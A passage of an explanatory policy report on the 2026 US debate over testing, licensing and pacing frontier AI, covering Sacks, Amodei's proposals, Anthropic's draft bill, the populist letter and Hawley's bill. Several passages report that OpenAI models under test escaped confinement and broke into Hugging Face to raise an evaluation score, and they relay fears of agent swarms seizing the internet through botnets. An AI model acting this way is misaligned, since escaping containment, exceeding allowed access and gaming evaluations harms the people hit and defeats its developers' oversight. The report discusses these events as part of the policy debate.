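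The fourth premise conflicts with Zuckerberg's claims that developers copy innovations within months and that people always want the most advanced model. If he is right, customers will switch back when a better American model appears, and briefly losing the lead would do limited harm. Sacks's account would be more accurate if businesses built their systems around one country's models and found it expensive to switch.

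The events of June 2026 offer some support for Sacks on this point. After the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5, the British government began to assess what losing American models would cost its economy, according to a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources and summarised by Kahn. Britain has also invested in its own AI hardware and models. An ally was thinking harder about alternatives after an interruption of less than three weeks. But that interruption came from a sudden order that singled out foreigners, and a review with a published timetable would give customers much less reason to worry.

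Zuckerberg allows for exceptions, writing that taking longer to deal with new risks may produce safer results when American laboratories are further ahead. His case against delay therefore depends on the size of the lead and how dangerous the model is, which somebody would have to judge each time. He would leave that judgment to companies and officials working closely together, while supporters of testing want a public procedure.

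Opponents of federal oversight also disagree about how else to protect the US lead in AI. Zuckerberg calls export controls on chips "the right strategic move", while Nvidia has lobbied for permission to sell more of its chips in China.

### Does voluntary review harden into licensing?

Sacks fears that a voluntary testing scheme would become compulsory. To run one, the government has to decide which models to cover, choose the tests and hire the testers. Companies then get used to submitting their models, and customers start to ask whether a model has been through the process. After an accident, or under a new president, Congress could make the process compulsory with a short amendment. If developers also had to wait for the results, the country would have a licensing system without having openly debated one.

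In August 2026 Sacks called the proposed self-regulator a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" (quoted in Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026). He was particularly worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall an open model if it does badly in a later test, so a compulsory system would probably treat it more strictly than a model kept on a company's own servers.

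Some proposals would make the voluntary system compulsory or allow it to become so. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the FINRA-style body in July. Under his plan, it would begin with voluntary tests that could later become mandatory for any model distributed in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Membership in FINRA itself is required by law for most brokers who deal with the public. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has introduced a bill that would replace the June order's voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

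The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, however, describes the White House repeatedly weakening compulsory plans up to September. By then it was considering two industry-run models, the FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one Hollywood's trade association runs for films. Warner's bill had not become law by early December, and a general licensing system would still need an act of Congress.

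The best answer to Sacks is that the government can still intervene without a formal process. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without one, officials would seek access privately, on terms that varied from case to case, and would overreact when a serious threat appeared. Less than three weeks later, Commerce used an export-control letter to take Anthropic's best models off the market. Trump had signed the June order by then, but the voluntary testing framework it called for was still two months away, and Commerce's action did not depend on it.

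Sacks is right that a voluntary testing programme makes a compulsory one easier to build. That is an objection only if compulsory testing would be a mistake, and the argument that voluntary testing may gradually become licensing cannot settle whether it would be. A legislator who feared that outcome could support a voluntary programme with a statutory deadline, after which a company may release its model whatever the testers think.

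### Do fixed rules go out of date too quickly?

Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, directs the federal personnel office and co-chairs the AI task force that Trump created in autumn 2026. He told Curi (*Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026) that the worst course would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it. A law must specify which models it covers and what their developers must do. Congress rarely revises laws quickly, and new models appear every few weeks, so the law will soon burden safe models, miss some dangerous ones, or require tests that no longer reveal much.

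Training compute is the clearest example of this argument. Legislators often define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train it. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>. Sacks says that leading models now use about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If that figure is right, the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in Biden's 2023 order would be a tenth of what leading models use about three years later.

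A low threshold brings in smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. This concession shifts his objection from regulation itself to which companies it should cover.

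Drafters can set a rule's scope better by letting an agency raise the compute threshold each year, or by exempting companies with little revenue or small training budgets, as Amodei says many of the rules Anthropic has supported do. They can also define covered models by what the models can do, as the June order does. Raising the compute threshold in step with the largest models is risky because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. A model trained with far less computing than the largest ones may still be able to do what alarmed officials a year or two earlier.

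The opponents' alternatives suggest that a law can last if it imposes a general duty. Kupor and other officials expect securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors, to give force to outside audits and reports to company boards. Congress passed its main securities statutes in the 1930s, and product liability, which Sacks prefers, is also old. Neither depends on a technical threshold. Congress could likewise require developers to test for serious dangers and report what they find, and leave the choice of tests to people who can change them.

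### Can government testers keep up?

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former FTC chief technologist, makes a more practical objection. He counted six model releases in three months, and the draft order included a 90-day review. If every developer had used the full period, all six models could have been under examination at once. Sacks predicts that a regulatory agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

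CAISI's $10 million budget would limit how thoroughly it could examine each model. At Chilson's rate, developers would release 24 models a year. If CAISI spent its entire budget on them, it would have a little over $400,000 for each, which would have to cover pay for specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. An overstretched examiner can make companies wait or examine their models superficially. Superficial checks may do more harm, because the public could mistake them for proof that a model is safe.

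CAISI has done more than this suggests, completing over 40 evaluations by May. Unnamed sources told Curi that by October its voluntary reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though outsiders can't tell how thorough they were. Britain's far larger spending suggests that CAISI's size is a choice that Congress and the White House could change. Chilson's point is therefore a strong reason not to impose a long compulsory review on the present staff, but only a weak reason to rule one out permanently.

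Hassabis's plan would avoid the budget problem by making the laboratories pay for the testing body, but an examiner who relies on companies for money has a reason to go easy on them. Sacks has already questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. The federal office that supervises national banks partly solves this problem by funding itself through compulsory fees and not letting a bank choose a more lenient examiner within the office. Sacks would presumably object to such an agency, but it would come closer to the independence he asks for than an auditor chosen by the company.

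Testing capacity also matters much less if a slow tester cannot stop a release. Each week of backlog delays a product's release under an approval system, but a testing law with a deadline lets the company release the model once the deadline passes, and the public bears the risk of an unfinished test. Zuckerberg's checkpoints would help in either case because testers could start months before training ended. They would still need to examine the finished model, since the last stages of training can add abilities that earlier checkpoints lacked.

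## Why did the heads of leading AI companies ask for rules?

While Sacks and Zuckerberg were arguing against a federal examiner, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company all said in September 2026 that AI was advancing too fast. But they differed on what to do about it. Anthropic wanted a law letting the government stop a release, OpenAI said it would welcome federal standards, and Musk said only that he agreed about the pace.

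### The warnings that came first

By late July OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confined environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. The models were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He also told a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

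Employees were already pressing for something similar. An open letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, drew 1,224 signatures from staff at frontier companies, and Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* puts the later total above 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the means to slow down, which is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Amodei signed the letter, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially supported it.

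Jacob Coxon, 27, went further after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate given the commercial pressure around it, but not fake. He thought the Hugging Face break-in had made agreements between American developers more feasible, and that the developers might consider a temporary moratorium on more capable models.

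Statements by Coxon and Evan Hubinger make it hard to believe that such warnings are only advertising for a powerful product, as people often claim. Coxon is hard to accuse of advertising because he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everybody within a decade, though this is a personal judgement that nobody can check.

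### What Amodei proposed

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in could have gone far worse. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

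By "pacing" Amodei does not mean a halt. Developers would go on training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
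2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that he considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses the most feasible, and a speed limit on self-improving AI the hardest.

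The same day, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked Congress for a national law that would make testing compulsory and let the government stop the most advanced models if they "prove to be unsafe" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei's own proposal in June also included a power to block models, and would have had outsiders test them for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison suggests something stricter than a power to block, since an airliner cannot carry passengers until that agency has certified it.

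### What the others endorsed, and what they have done

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply, in which he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. He did not mention a power to block models, and in June he had lobbied against compulsory approval. A few days after the reply, he welcomed the idea of a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting.

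OpenAI has taken some steps of its own. In August, before any of these statements, it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In September it postponed its stock-market listing for the year while it continued its safety work. In November it announced agreements with four outside assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

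Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Anthropic is a large customer for his data-centre capacity, which gives him a reason to stay on good terms with Amodei, although Anthropic would need less of that capacity if it trained fewer models. Google's position is even less clear. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) lists Google among the companies whose leaders wanted a slower pace, but quotes nobody from it. The plan for an industry-funded testing body that Hassabis, Google's AI chief, proposed in July is better evidence of what he wants, but it doesn't address the pace of development.

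Anthropic, which wrote the September plan, has done the most to carry it out. In October it gave six staff members of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also disclosed a delay in training. On 4 December it shared figures on how well its successive models predict text, which *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats as a possible measure of the speed of progress.

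Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, rejects the comparison. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and he adds in his newsletter that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish bad news about Anthropic but cannot fine the company or stop a training run. The arrangement does let outsiders learn whether a company keeps its promises, and any later law or agreement on the pace of AI development would need someone in that role.

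### Are they trying to shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture occurs when established firms shape rules to their own advantage, even if they act in good faith. Such rules can impose costs that fall hardest on start-ups, restrict a cheaper kind of product, or let the leading firms cooperate in ways the law otherwise forbids.

Venture investors make all these accusations. Palihapitiya wrote on the day the essay came out that Amodei was making the case "to stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Sacks made a more specific accusation in July, when he attacked proposals to treat Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual-property theft. American companies such as the coding start-up Cursor have built products on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and he said such a label would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't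 Want Competition* (2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free models that customers can run on their own computers compete with it directly. But the dispute over who copied whom doesn't settle whether a company is right about testing.

Critics of the industry outside the investor camp share some of the suspicion. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI commercially and is preparing to go public. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, thinks that a race costing billions may not be the best pitch to investors, which would give companies reasons unrelated to safety to want a slower race. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the large companies want "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

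The laws Anthropic has supported don't fit well with the accusation that it wants rules to burden smaller rivals. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their heavier duties to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so most of the burden falls on Anthropic and its largest competitors. According to an analysis in Lawfare, start-ups deny that the threshold spares them. They may be right, since a large customer can demand the same safety documents from an exempt supplier, and a start-up that plans to grow has to prepare for the threshold. Even so, a company that wanted to burden small rivals would be unlikely to support exempting them from the heavier duties.

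How limits on the speed of AI development affect competition depends on their design. If every developer could improve its models only at a fixed rate, today's leaders would stay ahead for as long as the rule lasted. A rule that made only the most capable models wait would let other developers catch up. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that nobody will agree to a slowdown that ruins them, but Palihapitiya fears a slowdown that keeps the leaders in place.

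### Could they slow down on their own?

Sacks responded to the September statements by saying that companies worried about the pace should slow themselves down, and that they did not need Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Basu reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, repeated the argument on television.

The companies reply that they face a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers may both prefer a slower race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival slows down, a developer can take the rival's customers by speeding up, and if its rival speeds up, a careful developer loses customers, staff and investors. Both therefore race, which neither wanted. An enforceable agreement would solve this, but Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competitors who agree to hold back their products may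 break antitrust law. Felstead (2025) adds in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety tests and information sharing. Sacks opposes relief from antitrust law, so the companies are left to act alone or ask for legislation.

The companies' own conduct gives Sacks some support. OpenAI paused training in the summer and then slowed Astra. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and the company is still at the front. He also believes that one company's good practice spreads because recruits and customers start asking its competitors for it. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators on the day Anthropic made it, which fits that theory well.

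Evaluators cost little, though, compared with releasing a major model late. A short delay is weak evidence that a company could hold back for the year or two that Amodei wants while Meta and the Chinese developers carried on. Sacks's remedy also works only on companies that are already worried. A developer that thought the danger was exaggerated would continue at full speed and gain customers, and the public would face most of the same risk.

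The companies could still do more alone than they have. Delaying an IPO, for example, costs money but does not require a rival's consent. OpenAI delayed its own, while Karpf complained that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

### The bill that Anthropic wrote

Politico, citing three unnamed people who knew of the effort, reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing a confidential draft bill to congressional offices. It also published the draft, which let the public compare the company's speeches with its lobbying. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said that it represented the policy framework the company had promoted since June.

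Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each frontier developer and its models. The developer could pay its evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

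The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not those on child safety and several other subjects. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Safety advocates attacked all three parts, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects their objections. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress, would instead license evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The ban on result-based fees would not prevent this, because a developer unhappy with one evaluator could hire another the next year.

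Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market. He also thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would close the route through the states and leave only a narrow federal one.

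The word "imminent" causes another difficulty. A test can show that a model finds serious flaws in hospital software, but the damage depends on whether a criminal later uses the model. A developer could truthfully tell the judge that nobody had planned an attack yet.

The draft had some merits, and Hashim prefers it to the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. The demand for a judge also makes sense from Anthropic, which Commerce had shut out of its own market in June with a private letter. Under a procedure like the draft's, officials would have had to prove their case against Fable 5 before taking it away from anyone. Hashim thinks the experience with the June letter explains the bill, and he quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules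 on everyone.

Weak blocking powers and cheap evaluators would have helped every developer the bill covered, including Anthropic's rivals, so this is a different kind of self-interest from the one Sacks describes. The best evidence for Sacks's view is the low computing threshold, which he says would eventually have covered much smaller companies.

The draft also fell short of Anthropic's published policy. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month treated evaluator licensing as a federal task and asked courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states. The spokesperson was therefore only partly right to say that the bill represented the framework.

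Anthropic retreated in stages. Within days Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, admitted that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On 30 November Amodei published a new outline for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wrote that federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a cold reception outside Anthropic.

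A week later, Amodei conceded that the leaked draft should not have looked like a finished bill and that its preemption clause was too broad, according to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese report that includes a translation of his post. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he said some congressional offices had asked for the text, his staff had gone beyond their task and he had not read it. His account is hard to reconcile with the October statement by the company's spokesperson, who called the same document a set of "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei promised to support state and federal bills that follow his five elements, or to seek changes to bills that do not.

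## Why do populists demand mandatory testing and government approval?

Anthropic's draft bill would have required officials to persuade a court before blocking a model. Five months earlier, a group of Trump's supporters had asked him for a much stronger rule, which would bar the public release of any dangerous model until the government approved it.

### The letter of May 2026

On 15 May 2026 Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against the AI industry, sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures. The signatories argued that AI had moved far beyond chatbots that help with homework, and that reckless use of the strongest systems could endanger computer networks, banks, elections, critical infrastructure and the armed forces. They wrote that no corporation should have "unilateral authority" to release such technology without meaningful evaluation (Gizmodo, *Steve Bannon Petitions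 Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*). They also rejected self-policing because "we cannot trust these companies" (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026).

The populists wanted an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of "potentially dangerous" frontier models before deployment, according to the radio station WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Approval is the strongest of these demands, and even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from it, according to Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the letter.

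A general approval rule would need a statute, so an executive order was probably the wrong way to impose one. The phrase "potentially dangerous" would also need a definition, since it could cover every frontier model or only a handful.

The best-known signatory was Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist early in his first term, who now hosts the *War Room* podcast. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, was an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She helped arrange the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but did not take part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organiser, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group.

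About three dozen church leaders signed the letter too. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Few of the signatories are technical experts, so the letter is better evidence of opinion on the right than of the models' capabilities.

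### What the signatories fear

The letter's main argument is about security. It warns that models can already, or soon will, help people design biological weapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Testing before release is well suited to these fears because examiners can measure whether a model has such abilities.

But many people came to the movement for other reasons. Bannon has warned his audience for more than a year that AI could devastate employment. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or take their own lives (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, started speaking in churches after he heard that a friend's attachment to an AI companion had nearly ended a marriage. He is new to politics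 and wants "common-sense regulation", according to *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, 2026).

Religious leaders also object to what AI might do to human dignity. In 2025 the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump, in *Christianity in the Age of AI*, that nearly every religious tradition warns against a world without the need to work. Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who became an editor on Bannon's show, attacks transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits. He thinks it places human invention above God's creation. Allen does not fear that AI will destroy humanity, but he found the warnings compelling enough to build a movement on.

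Distrust of Silicon Valley unites these groups. Kremer wrote in April that the same "Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" now wanted to develop AI without restrictions. The same grievance had helped turn Republicans against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

Testing models before release would do little about several of these complaints. A model could pass every test for hacking and weapons risks and still replace office workers, perhaps faster because businesses trusted it. Examiners could simulate conversations with a distressed teenager, but no test would show whether an AI companion will harm a particular marriage. If officials approved models only on security grounds, many signatories would get little of what they want, but if officials also weighed jobs, faith and family life, they would have a say over much of the economy.

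### Why would opponents of big government want a federal veto?

In 2017 Bannon named the "deconstruction of the administrative state" as an aim of Trump's first government, and the Tea Party grew out of anger at federal spending and bailouts. Bannon and Kremer now want federal officials to decide whether a company may sell an AI product.

Populists justify mandatory testing and government approval by treating AI companies as a more dangerous unelected power than government officials. Conservatives usually use the phrase "unelected elites" for officials, but the letter's signatories use it for AI executives who experiment on the public. An elected president can restrain these executives, and the signatories addressed this president in flattering terms. They also described the danger as a threat to national security, an area where American conservatives have long accepted a strong state.

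Kremer's own account of Washington makes the plan harder to defend. She told the AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that the technology companies had "bought off everybody" there. If she is right, the companies would have every reason to buy influence over an approval agency too, and the agency could then approve their models while delaying a rival's.

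A veto would also pass to the next president. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, argues in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that institutions with no conservative representation would write and enforce the safety standards, and that they would use "safety" to suppress politically inconvenient answers. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting refusals to a few grounds, such as hacking and biological weapons. But the signatories' own list of risks includes election integrity, which officials could hardly assess without judging political speech. Kremer, who denied the result of the 2020 election, would probably disagree with a Democratic administration about which models threatened elections.

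### Does the comparison with aviation work?

The signatories wrote that the most powerful AI deserves "the same seriousness and care" as nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and aviation systems, which go through rigorous certification. Amodei also used the aviation comparison in June, so it appeals well beyond the populist right.

The Federal Aviation Administration judges new airliners against published standards. The case for doing the same with AI is that an accident could hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and that customers cannot inspect the product themselves. However, AI has no comparable standards. Engineers can calculate the load a wing must bear and test a real wing against it, but the quarrel over Fable's jailbreak showed that there is no agreed limit for an AI's hacking ability. An AI agency would therefore rely far more on judgement, which leaves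 more room for favouritism.

Another difference is that certifying a new airliner takes years, while AI developers release models every few weeks. An agency could approve a family of models and then examine only the changes, much as aviation regulators do with modified aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of this approach. Regulators treated it as an update to an older design and left much of the checking to Boeing's staff, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

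A company generally needs a licence just to possess nuclear material, but the signatories asked only for AI models to be approved before deployment. Two months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so the rule in the letter would not have applied. A rule based on nuclear licensing would also cover training and internal use, but it would be hard to enforce by tracking models alone, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. Regulators would probably have to track chips and data centres too.

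### Who is behind the campaign?

Opponents call Humans First "astroturf", meaning a campaign that wealthy interests have disguised as a popular movement. They believe established AI-safety organisations created it to persuade conservatives to support regulation.

Much of what they report about the origins of Humans First is correct. In 2025 Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and lobbying nonprofit, and they discussed starting a movement. Zhang and another CAIS employee incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organisers, told NBC News that CAIS had incubated the group and given it an initial loan (*MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*). The group launched publicly in March with a left wing and a right wing, and in April it became purely conservative under Kremer. In the summer,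 Kremer told Transformer that the group had not repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was.

CAIS has received money from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Coefficient Giving's main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has also invested in Anthropic. Transformer, which reported the CAIS funding, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own primary funder.

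Two other signatories work for groups with similar connections. Mickle reports that the action arm of Steinhauser's alliance receives donations from some people with ties to effective altruism. Van Beek's employer, the Future of Life Institute, has received $665.8 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. The institute brought religious leaders, trade unionists, progressives and Trump supporters together in New Orleans to prepare the Pro-Human AI Declaration, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. It published the declaration in March, and Bannon signed it.

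The accusers have interests too. Sacks shared Schachtel's essay while he was AI czar, and Musk called its findings "troubling", although the Musk Foundation has given money to the Future of Life Institute. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a political group. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz helps fund.

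Kremer says Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz and that she does not know who he is. But an unpaid loan is also a form of support, regardless of who originally provided the money. She also told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not donated to CAIS for several years and that her group had already separated from CAIS when she joined. That last claim is hard to reconcile with what Steinhauser told Transformer, which is that people at CAIS had asked him who could lead the conservative half and that he recommended Kremer at the start of the year.

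Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a front, telling NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." His later departure from Humans First supports his denial. He left because the group had aligned itself with one party, even though this made it more useful for winning over Republicans. Schachtel allows that Bannon's doubts about AI may be genuine, and accuses the organisers of exploiting such views rather than inventing them.

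The group's protests are weaker evidence of popular support than they look. In July it held a national day of protest against data centres. At one demonstration in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people of varied politics, most of whom knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They were clearly angry, but they had come to stop a local building project, and nothing suggests they had a view on licensing AI models.

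The group's influence on the White House is also doubtful. An unnamed source told Axios, in *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), that nobody in Humans First had any access or influence there. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that Trump would eventually understand what his base wanted. When Trump signed a voluntary testing order in June, Steinhauser objected that the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", California Insider reported in *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*.

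### Hawley's bill for compulsory evaluation

In Congress, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has done the most to turn these demands into legislation. On 29 September 2025, well before the letter, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Its main terms are:

- **Agency:** The Energy Department would set up an evaluation programme within 90 days. It would offer classified testing, with attacks on the safeguards at least as strong as those expected in the real world.
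- **Coverage:** The law would apply to systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by a joint resolution.
- **Duties:** Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the programme needed on request, including code, training data and model weights.
- **Penalties:** Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting those duties. Each day of violation would bring a fine of at least $1 million.
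- **Next steps:** Within 360 days the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill provides for mandatory testing but falls short of what the letter's signatories demanded. A developer must participate in testing and supply information before deployment, but no clause requires its model to pass. Readers have disagreed about whether this amounts to government approval. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on deployment until a model meets safety criteria, and Reason (2025) also refers to testing and approval, but the text supports a narrower reading.

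In practice, the department might still be able to delay a release. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not define participation, so officials could argue that a developer had not complied while they were still asking for material. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the scheme de facto regulation and predicts that it would become formal regulation. The bill gives some grounds for that prediction, since under it the department would recommend licensing requirements and consider nationalisation if superintelligence seems likely.

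The bill's duties would begin before a model is released, so it would suit an incident like the one at Hugging Face better than the letter would. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin training a covered system, so officials could ask for information about an unreleased model. But the bill provides no new money for the work, and a government store of several companies' weights would be a tempting target for spies.

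The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the bill at the end of September.

### The hearing on rogue AI
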